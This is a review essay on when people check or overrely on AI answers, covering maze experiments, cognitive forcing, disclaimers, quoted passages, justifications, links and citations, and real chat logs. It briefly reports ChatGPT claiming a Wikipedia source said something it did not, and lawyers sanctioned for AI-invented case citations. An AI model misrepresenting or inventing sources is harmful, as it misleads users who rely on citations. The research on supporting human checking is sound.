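### Accepting, checking or solving alone

A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or set it aside and solve the problem alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but catches no mistakes. An explanation that doesn't make checking much easier than solving gives people no new reason to check, so many will still accept the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments tested explanations that saved too little effort. In Bansal and colleagues' law-school task, for example, following the written argument was about as much work as answering the question. The reviews in the same experiment may have been so easy to judge that an explanation could save little effort. These are guesses about results that were already known, so they needed a new test.

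A simple break-even rule can illustrate the account, although Vasconcelos and colleagues do not use one themselves. Checking is worthwhile when:

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check catches 90 per cent of its mistakes, and each mistake costs $10. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 = $1.80, so it is worth doing if it costs less.

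Suppose the office manager's time is worth $30 an hour. Reading a quoted clause takes her a minute, which costs $0.50. Without the quotation, she would have to spend half an hour on the contract, which would cost $15.

| | Cost of her time | Average loss from remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Read the quoted clause | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
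| Read the whole contract | $15.00 | $0.20 | $15.20 |

She does best to read the clause if she has it and otherwise to accept the answer. Having the clause can therefore change what she does even if her trust in the assistant stays the same. If she doesn't have it, an experimenter would record overreliance every time she accepted a wrong answer, even though reading the contract each time would leave her worse off.

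The rule also implies that people have less reason to check a better AI. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent, checking a $10 answer is worth only $0.18, which is less than even the one-minute reading costs. Checking can still be worthwhile when an error would cause a large loss. If a missed deadline would commit the company to another year of cleaning at $6,000, a check is worth $108.

The rule simplifies real decisions by leaving out cases where a careless check leads someone to reject a right answer. It also depends on the manager knowing how often the assistant is wrong. If she overestimates its accuracy, she will check too rarely, even if she weighs everything else sensibly.

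### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in all. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the correct one. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right about 80 per cent of the time, which was close to how well people did alone.

Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Participants practised with feedback, so they could learn that the AI made mistakes, but nobody told them how often.

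The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. Without a path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the 25×25 mazes than on the 10×10 mazes, as the account predicts. The path clearly reduced overreliance only on the 50×50 mazes. The table shows this result alongside the results of three later comparisons. A positive estimate means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first.

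| Comparison | Maze size | Estimated difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted path | 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | 25×25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | 50×50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
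| $0.01 bonus vs $0.50 bonus | 50×50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path, with bonuses | 50×50 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These estimates are probably differences in log odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The paper's appendix gives the formulas for the statistical models but does not name the scale. The estimates cannot be in percentage points, because one interval elsewhere in the results runs up to 153.76, and no two percentages can differ by that much. If they are in log odds, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path. For someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions, the path would lower that share to about 15 per cent.

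The intervals for the two smaller sizes are wide, so a path may help there too, by less than the study could reliably detect.

To make the explanation harder to use, the researchers replaced the path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Both versions described the same route, but people accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions. In an unplanned analysis, the directions made no detectable difference compared with no explanation. This counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence, since a long, hard-to-follow explanation did not make them more accepting. However, the comparison between directions and paths was not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the people who saw directions separately, after the participants who saw paths.

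They then tried to make mistakes impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as an early sign that people rarely accept an answer they know is wrong. But this was a very small sample. Even if 18 per cent of people sometimes accepted wrong suggestions under these conditions, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

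Another study paid each of its 114 participants a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer on half of the mazes and $0.50 on the other half. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. This is good evidence that people partly choose how much effort to make, because the explanations they saw stayed the same and only the pay changed.

But pay cannot be the only benefit. In the studies without bonuses, participants received a flat $4 no matter how many mazes they got right. Someone who cared only about money would have accepted every suggestion, yet many people rejected wrong ones. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do the job properly.

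### The price of an easier explanation

The last of the five studies measured how much people valued an explanation, using a method psychologists call cognitive effort discounting. Its 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. The offer for the explanation option fell each time they chose it and rose each time they turned it down. After five choices, the offer should be near the amount at which the person has no preference between the two options. If that amount is 70 credits, the explanation is worth about 30 credits to that person.

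People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a 25×25 maze than in a 10×10 maze (95 per cent interval 5 to 29). In 25×25 mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28).

The published formula for adjusting the offers does not quite match this procedure. If someone chose the explanation twice in a row, the formula would lower the offer to 25 credits and then raise it to 37.5 instead of lowering it again. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the exact prices are unreliable, but the comparisons may still hold because every explanation went through the same process.

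Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people value explanations that save them effort. This does not establish their broader conclusion that people make a strategic decision to overrely, because people might value an explanation, here a path through the maze, because it makes the task more pleasant, whether or not they use it to catch mistakes. People valued the path more in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 ones, even though it had not clearly reduced overreliance in either.

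### From mazes to documents

A maze is useful for this research because an experimenter can make it harder, or make its explanation easier to follow, without changing the question. It has one right answer, and solving it takes no specialist knowledge. With four exits, a person guessing would match a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, so when people accept a wrong suggestion, it is usually because the AI influenced them.

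The simulated explanations were much better than real ones, however, because they contained a visible fault whenever the suggestion was wrong, and only then. A real assistant might support a wrong notice date with a genuine clause that a later amendment has replaced. The office manager could read that clause in a minute, but she would have almost no chance of catching the error. The blue path is even less realistic, because a program that can tell where a path crosses a wall could discard that path and look for another without showing it to anyone.

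It is also unclear how much people weighed the costs. They may have noticed a line through a wall and rejected the suggestion without ever deciding to check it. The bonus study is harder to explain this way, because the faults were just as visible when the bonus was $0.01 as when it was $0.50.

Before their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, sometimes with the AI's answer highlighted. The effects did not appear large, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the results. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. In one of the studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the longer text without highlighting wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched it.

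That reason is plausible, but it means they turned to mazes after a reading task failed to show what they expected, and reading a contract is more like the task they abandoned. A 40-page contract is much harder to skim than five paragraphs, so a quotation could still save the manager a lot of work. The maze results alone cannot show how long a document has to be before people check the quotation instead of accepting the answer.

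### Making people think before they accept

A designer can instead leave the check as it is and use cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, which use methods such as checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. It was correct for 75 per cent of the meals. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so a person could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

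In the ordinary designs, people saw all this immediately, sometimes with a note that the AI was unsure. One forcing design made them choose for themselves first and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table covers the first part of the task, picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
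|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, from 64 to 48 per cent. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, not a significant change. Even with forcing, people did far worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

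Overall performance did not improve. Buçinca and colleagues did not report a separate underreliance rate, but we can estimate it roughly from their averages. When the AI was right, people seem to have picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 per cent with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the large gain on meals where the AI was wrong.

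People found the forcing designs more complex, but their average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and not significantly so. Across the experiment, people who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations are the main evidence for the common summary of the experiment, that people disliked the designs that worked best. Effective designs may have put people off, or people who already trusted the AI may have checked it less.

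The dislike was clearer among people who scored high on a "need for cognition" questionnaire, which measures how much people enjoy thinking hard. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust at 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without. They also benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent, compared with a non-significant rise from 3 to 6 per cent among everyone else. Forcing may therefore widen the gap between the two groups. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind for highlighted paths in the largest mazes, but their estimate was imprecise.

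They suggest that forcing works by making it take more time or effort just to rely on the AI. This explanation fits the design in which people choose first, because someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's with almost no extra effort. It fits the 30-second delay less well, since people have to wait whether or not they think about the meal. The delay may help because they have nothing better to do than think about the meal while they wait.

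### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult law-school reasoning questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They gave a first answer, read advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again.

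One group saw the advice as written. A second saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument that supported the answer without stating it. The researchers arranged for the advice on the law-school questions to be right half of the time so that they could study reactions to both correct and incorrect advice.

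The table shows the law-school cases in which someone's first answer differed from the advice. Overreliance here includes switching from one wrong answer to another, which Schemmer and colleagues' measure leaves out.

| | Overreliance: wrong advice accepted | Underreliance: right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
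| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting words and withholding the answer both reduced overreliance significantly. Underreliance rose in both groups, and although neither rise was significant, they could matter a lot with a more accurate AI. Suppose people disagreed with the AI 100 times, the AI was right in 80 of those cases, and the rates in the table stayed the same. People who saw plain advice would make about 38 mistakes by accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. People who saw highlighted words would make 46, even though they accepted less wrong advice.

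Of the three, only the disclaimer lowered both rates, and neither change was clearly significant by itself. Bo and colleagues also divided the rate at which people accepted right advice by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. With the disclaimer, this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), the only significant result among 12 comparisons of the ratio. The disclaimer did not have the same effect on the jar estimates. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning they see every time.

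None of the three made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Across all groups, people got 36 per cent of the law-school questions right before the advice and 46 per cent after it. They would have reached 62 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

In the jar task, Bo and colleagues withheld the answer by removing the last step of the calculation, so people had to finish the arithmetic to find out what the model advised. If any move towards the advice counts as acceptance, overreliance fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but underreliance rose from 9 to 33 per cent. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, people also spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on plain advice. The researchers think many people found that the advice was not worth the effort. The cost-benefit account would predict this, because the design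 made the advice harder to use but no easier to check.

People also took longer with highlighting, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. One difficulty is that a word can be improbable even when the claim is not in doubt. An assistant could split its probability between "cancel" and "terminate", which mean the same thing, yet assign a high probability to a wrong date.

The experiment may understate what such designs can do. Everyone, including the people who saw plain advice, had to answer first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers also asked participants not to consult anything else, so those reminded to verify the advice could use only their own reasoning.

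### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models now often show a step-by-step plan before starting a longer task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether forcing questions about such plans help people find mistakes. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers planted a mistake, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and the drafts for those tasks followed the faulty plans.

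Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing one of its steps. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. The researchers counted missing a planted mistake as overreliance and rejecting a sound draft as underreliance.

People who answered the question about assumptions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. They overrelied significantly less than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly less than people who answered no question. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The assumptions question may be better than the "what if" question, but the experiment does not show that either is better than no question. The assumptions group ended up with 45 people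 and the group without questions with 60, partly because some participants dropped out. If less careful participants were more likely to drop out when they had questions to answer, the assumptions question would look better than it was.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the main result. It reverses the order of all four groups, so the people who answered the assumptions question were the least accurate instead of the most. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without planted mistakes, possibly because the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong feedback. If they did, the analysis would support the assumptions question; otherwise, it would suggest that the question does harm. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the contradiction, designers have little reason to prefer either question. Participants found the "what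 if" question more helpful, although the people who answered it had missed the most mistakes.

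## Do sources and quoted passages help people catch errors in language-model answers?

If people check more when checking takes little effort, a quoted clause should help the office manager catch a wrong date more than the whole contract, a link, or a paragraph of reasons to believe the date would. Researchers have tested this by varying what accompanies a language model's answer and counting the mistakes people catch.

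### The full document, three passages or a justification

The closest test is a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which people checked details that a language model had extracted from documents (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, read three news articles about threatened species and filled in five fields for each, such as the study's location and main finding. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers also had the model write a plausible wrong answer for each field. The 162 participants each judged 15 answers, of which about 70 per cent were right.

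One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer and the name of the field. The last group saw a justification of the answer, written by a language model that was given the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
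| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the supporting material (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Only 70 per cent of the answers were right, so people who accepted 86.5 per cent of them must have accepted many wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at speed, accuracy and ratings would miss this and choose the justification, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

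We can estimate how many from the averages in the table. If r is the share of right answers that people accept and w is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then:

- Answers accepted = 0.7r + 0.3w
- Correct judgements = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives w = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the justification group, w is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60 per cent.

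| Estimates from the averages | Full article | Three passages | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

These percentages are calculated from the results Irons and colleagues report, and they are approximate because the share of right answers was 70 per cent only on average. Their tests on wrong answers put the groups in the same order. The justification group did worse than the article group by 1.18 standard deviations and worse than the passage group by 1.78, although a misprint in the paper gives the second comparison as the justification group against itself. Differences of 33 and 40 percentage points would fit those results if people's scores had standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points,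 which is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

The justification group trusted the AI most, gave its supporting material the highest average rating for usefulness, and caught the fewest errors. All three groups judged answers from the same source, with the same share of mistakes, so the justification group had no good reason to trust the AI more. They did not rate the justifications themselves as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers may have concluded that the AI was accurate.

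Which material is best depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the justification group would make the most correct judgements, at 92 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the article group and 84 per cent for the passage group. But the justification group would also accept six of every ten wrong answers, while the other groups would accept two or three. That could matter more than overall accuracy to someone building a medical dataset, because a wrong answer she accepts may stay in the dataset permanently, whereas rejecting a right answer means she has to check the article again.

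### What the justification group was told

Unlike the article and the passages, the justifications included a verdict on the answer. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, right or wrong. The model sometimes produced an argument against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers left those texts unchanged. People who accepted a wrong answer may have thought they had an independent second opinion, and they had no article to check for themselves.

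The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of missing evidence. A model that presented the relevant evidence without a recommendation might do less harm.

The wrong answers may also have been unusually easy to catch with passages. For an article about a Scottish bird, one wrong location was "Alberta, Canada", an error readers would notice at once from three paragraphs about Scotland. A real extraction error, such as a number from the wrong row of a table, could be harder to catch because the passages might include that number.

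Irons and colleagues also discarded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their results therefore show how well people check when they look at the evidence, but not how often they look in ordinary use. Participants were members of the public with little stake in the dataset, and professional curators might have been harder to persuade.

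### Passages and explanations together

An older experiment found a similar contrast. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some participants read ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. Others read an explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly.

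People were 73 per cent accurate with the passages and 74 per cent accurate with the explanation, compared with 59 per cent when they saw only the claim. They took about a minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. Although average accuracy was similar with the passages and the explanation, there was again a large difference in the errors people caught.

| Participants saw... | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
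|---|---|---|
| only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| the explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

On claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Accuracy was 35 per cent with the explanation alone and 43 per cent when the passages were added, which was not a significant improvement, even though people who saw both took as long as those who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. It still gives designers reason to doubt that placing evidence beside a persuasive explanation will counteract the explanation's influence.

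The last row shows the results when Si and colleagues removed the recommendation. ChatGPT argued side by side that the claim was true and that it was false, and participants had to choose between the arguments. They were much more accurate on the claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong and much less accurate on the ones it got right. Weighting the two figures by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69 per cent, below the 73 per cent for plain passages. This supports the suspicion that the verdict caused some of the harm in the CSIRO experiment, but it also shows that removing a verdict removes its benefits.

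A newer study found no such harm from explanations when the evidence was easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents in the same window as the claim. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

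People used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. People used 39 per cent of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, compared with 36 per cent without one. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Explanations replaced some of this reading, since 83 per cent of people without one opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations.

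Several differences from the earlier experiments could account for the result. The explanations pointed to particular parts of the evidence, so readers knew what to compare. Participants had two documents to read instead of ten passages. They also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so those with doubts did not have to decide that the AI was wrong. Being asked after every claim which information they had used may also have reminded participants to open it.

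Because every group had the evidence, the study cannot show how much the evidence helped. In a small pilot by Warren and colleagues, people judged the claims themselves without a time limit, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers then had participants choose whether to use its verdict and gave them five minutes per claim. When a document is short, evidence may help people so much that they have little use for the AI's answer.

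### Answers that draw on several passages

Passages work best when one of them answers the question. In an exploratory analysis of what happens when none does, Irons and colleagues divided their fields into simple ones, such as the study's location, and ones that required a list or a summary, such as the threats to a species.

For simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with a justification. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). Compared with the article group, the justification group erred by accepting far more of these answers, and the passage group erred by accepting fewer.

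If an answer lists three threats to a bird, three paragraphs quoted from an article may confirm those threats, but they cannot show that the article mentions no fourth. Fok and Weld illustrate this problem with a maze that has three exits. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers they could not fully confirm.

A search program can also miss the passage that matters. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, every claim needed at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify, and the ten retrieved passages contained all the necessary sentences for only 81.5 per cent of the claims. People who had passages were less accurate on the other claims. ChatGPT worked from the same passages, and its accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent. A person who relies on retrieved passages to catch the model's mistakes may therefore lack the evidence when the model is most likely to be wrong.

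### Links to web pages

Most assistants provide links rather than passages like these, so the reader has to open a page and find the relevant part. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half of the time, gave its answer with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

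| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' final answers that were right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row averages the results for right and wrong answers. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Links alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their effect differed significantly between the two.

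Even so, people who were given links did little better than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so wrong answers often seemed more plausible than right ones. That explains why people without any support accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. People would presumably catch more errors on easier questions.

Whether links work better alone or with an explanation again depends on the assistant's accuracy. At the rates in the table, people get more answers right with links alone if the assistant is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that, they get more right with an explanation added, although they catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Theta was much less accurate than the best systems available at the time, so with a good assistant, people would probably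 get fewer answers right with links alone.

The benefit was modest partly because people seldom opened the links. They opened one in 26 per cent of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they had opened a link, 24 per cent if they had links but ignored them, and 19.5 per cent if they had no links.

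People chose whether to open a link, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, although the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. A web page about human anatomy may contain the answer in only one of hundreds of sentences. A rough calculation suggests that almost half of the improvement on wrong answers came from cases where nobody opened a link. Kim and colleagues think links may prompt more careful thinking, and Warren and colleagues suggest people may have responded to the credibility of the sites.

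In these results too, the material people liked better was less helpful for finding mistakes. When Theta was wrong, participants rated its justification 5.5 out of 7 if they saw only an explanation and 3.9 if they saw only links, but they were nearly twice as likely to answer correctly with the links.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation can sometimes expose an error without any outside source. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader who compares the numbers can see that Brazil has roughly half of the continent's people.

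Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People accepted 70 per cent of those answers, compared with 83 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in the model's output, and with only three questions, people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's explanation when they had no passages to consult, accounting for 41 per cent of such cases.

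These results fit the view that people catch errors when checking takes little effort, since a contradiction within one paragraph can be found in seconds. But designers cannot count on a model's wrong answers to contain contradictions. If newer models contradict themselves less often but are still sometimes wrong, their remaining errors will be harder to notice.

### How a citation can fail

All the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and tended to be accurate, but readers of ordinary language-model answers cannot be sure that the sources are either.

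Sometimes the source does not say what the assistant claims. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was asked to support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins. It wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he did rank third, when he actually ranked fifth. The source may also be invented. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings that cited cases made up by AI. Readers can easily discover these failures, but only if they open the source or look for it.

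A genuine quotation can mislead by leaving out its context. One claim in Warren and colleagues' study was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that misrepresented a longer passage, which said that a windmill on a bad site might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. If an assistant quoted only the part about bad sites, a reader could find every quoted word in the source and still form a false belief. To catch the error, she would have to read the surrounding text, so the quotation would save her less time.

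The source can also be wrong or out of date, like a cancellation clause that a later amendment has replaced, so readers need to judge the source itself as well as whether it supports the answer. Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources to prevent bias, and participants complained that they could not fully trust the documents. Some looked for other signs of reliability, such as statistics, which unreliable sources can also contain.

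Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that answers from popular AI search engines frequently contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Those systems have since changed a great deal, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest. When Kim and colleagues collected sources from one such engine, Perplexity, in the summer of 2024, they found that all the sources existed and were relevant. But they checked sources for answers to only 12 trivia questions, and they did not verify every statement in those sources.

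An overall rate of citation support, even an up-to-date one, would not be enough to tell how well citations help people catch errors. Researchers would need to report support separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 80 right, and give citations that support 75 of their answers. The first assistant's citations support 74 right answers and 1 wrong one. The second's support 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones, because it often draws on outdated pages. A reader who accepts only supported answers will make 7 mistakes with the first assistant, rejecting 6 right answers and accepting 1 wrong one. With the second, the reader will make 35 mistakes, rejecting 20 right answers and accepting 15 wrong ones.

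### Citations as a sign of credibility

People who do not open a source may still take its presence as a sign that the answer is reliable. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot running on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some groups saw citations to pages found by searching the web for the answer's text, while others saw links picked at random from the answers to earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might have cited a page about cooking.

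People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some people must have noticed the difference. But Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with having none.

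People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 per cent. Hovering over a citation revealed its web address, so some of these checks may have involved no reading. People who checked more also reported less trust. Ding and colleagues take this as support for a theory that people monitor less when they trust more, but looking at an irrelevant link could equally have lowered someone's trust. Similarly, Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence, while those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations.

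Ding and colleagues did not record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so they could not tell whether the extra trust was warranted. A random citation gives no reason to trust an answer more, but a relevant one might justify a little more trust if assistants find sources more easily for true statements than for false ones. Conversely, 29 of Kim and colleagues' participants said they had rejected answers because there were no sources.

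In their review, Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The results with random citations suggest that sources nobody opens can also make an answer feel complete. The review also cites an experiment in which an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

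Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, check it, and act on it. Most of the studies they reviewed directly recorded only whether people acted on it. Studies of citations would also benefit from a group that sees irrelevant links, for the same reason that studies of trust need placebic explanations, which contain no useful information. If people accept as many right answers and reject as many wrong ones with irrelevant links as with relevant ones, the relevant links are not helping them verify the answers.

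## Do people check language-model answers in ordinary use?

Participants in experiments on sources know they are there to judge answers, whereas people using an assistant at work are trying to finish a task, and nobody asks them to decide whether each answer is right. Saved conversations and browsing records show part of what these users do.

### What people type next

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed two collections of real conversations, which together supplied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. ShareChat contains conversations that users had shared publicly, and the paper used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to take part.

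A language model sorted the pairs. About three quarters qualified for the main analysis because the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message responded to it. For example, suppose an assistant writes that applications close on Friday, according to an agency's official notice. A user who asks where the notice says so counts as checking, one who replies that the notice says Monday counts as challenging, whether or not she is right, and one who continues without questioning the date counts as accepting.

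Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of the 368,644 qualifying pairs. Much of this seems to have been disagreement. For example, after accepting one answer, users challenged the next one 10.1 per cent of the time and checked it 8.2 per cent of the time. A challenge is weak evidence that the user looked at a source, because they may already have known the right answer.

### Mentioning evidence and showing it

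Biswas and Lin distinguish words that suggest evidence from material that a user can inspect. If the office manager's assistant writes "according to your contract", it has only mentioned the evidence, but she can inspect that evidence if the assistant quotes the clause or links to page 14.

Of the qualifying answers, 31.9 per cent contained phrases that invoke research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent included an explicit web address. Counting other links and saved source records raised the latter share to just 1.46 per cent. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address (the correlation was 0.03). A human reviewer agreed with the phrase detector on about two thirds of a sample of roughly 20 answers it had flagged. Correcting for the detector's errors would lower the 31.9 per cent to about 21, which is still about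 16 times the share with a web address.

The 1.33 per cent figure describes the saved records, and users may have seen many more sources on screen. Perplexity is a search engine that cites its sources, but only 0.5 per cent of its answers in the records contained a web address, so the records are probably missing most of its citations. The conversations also go back as far as 2023.

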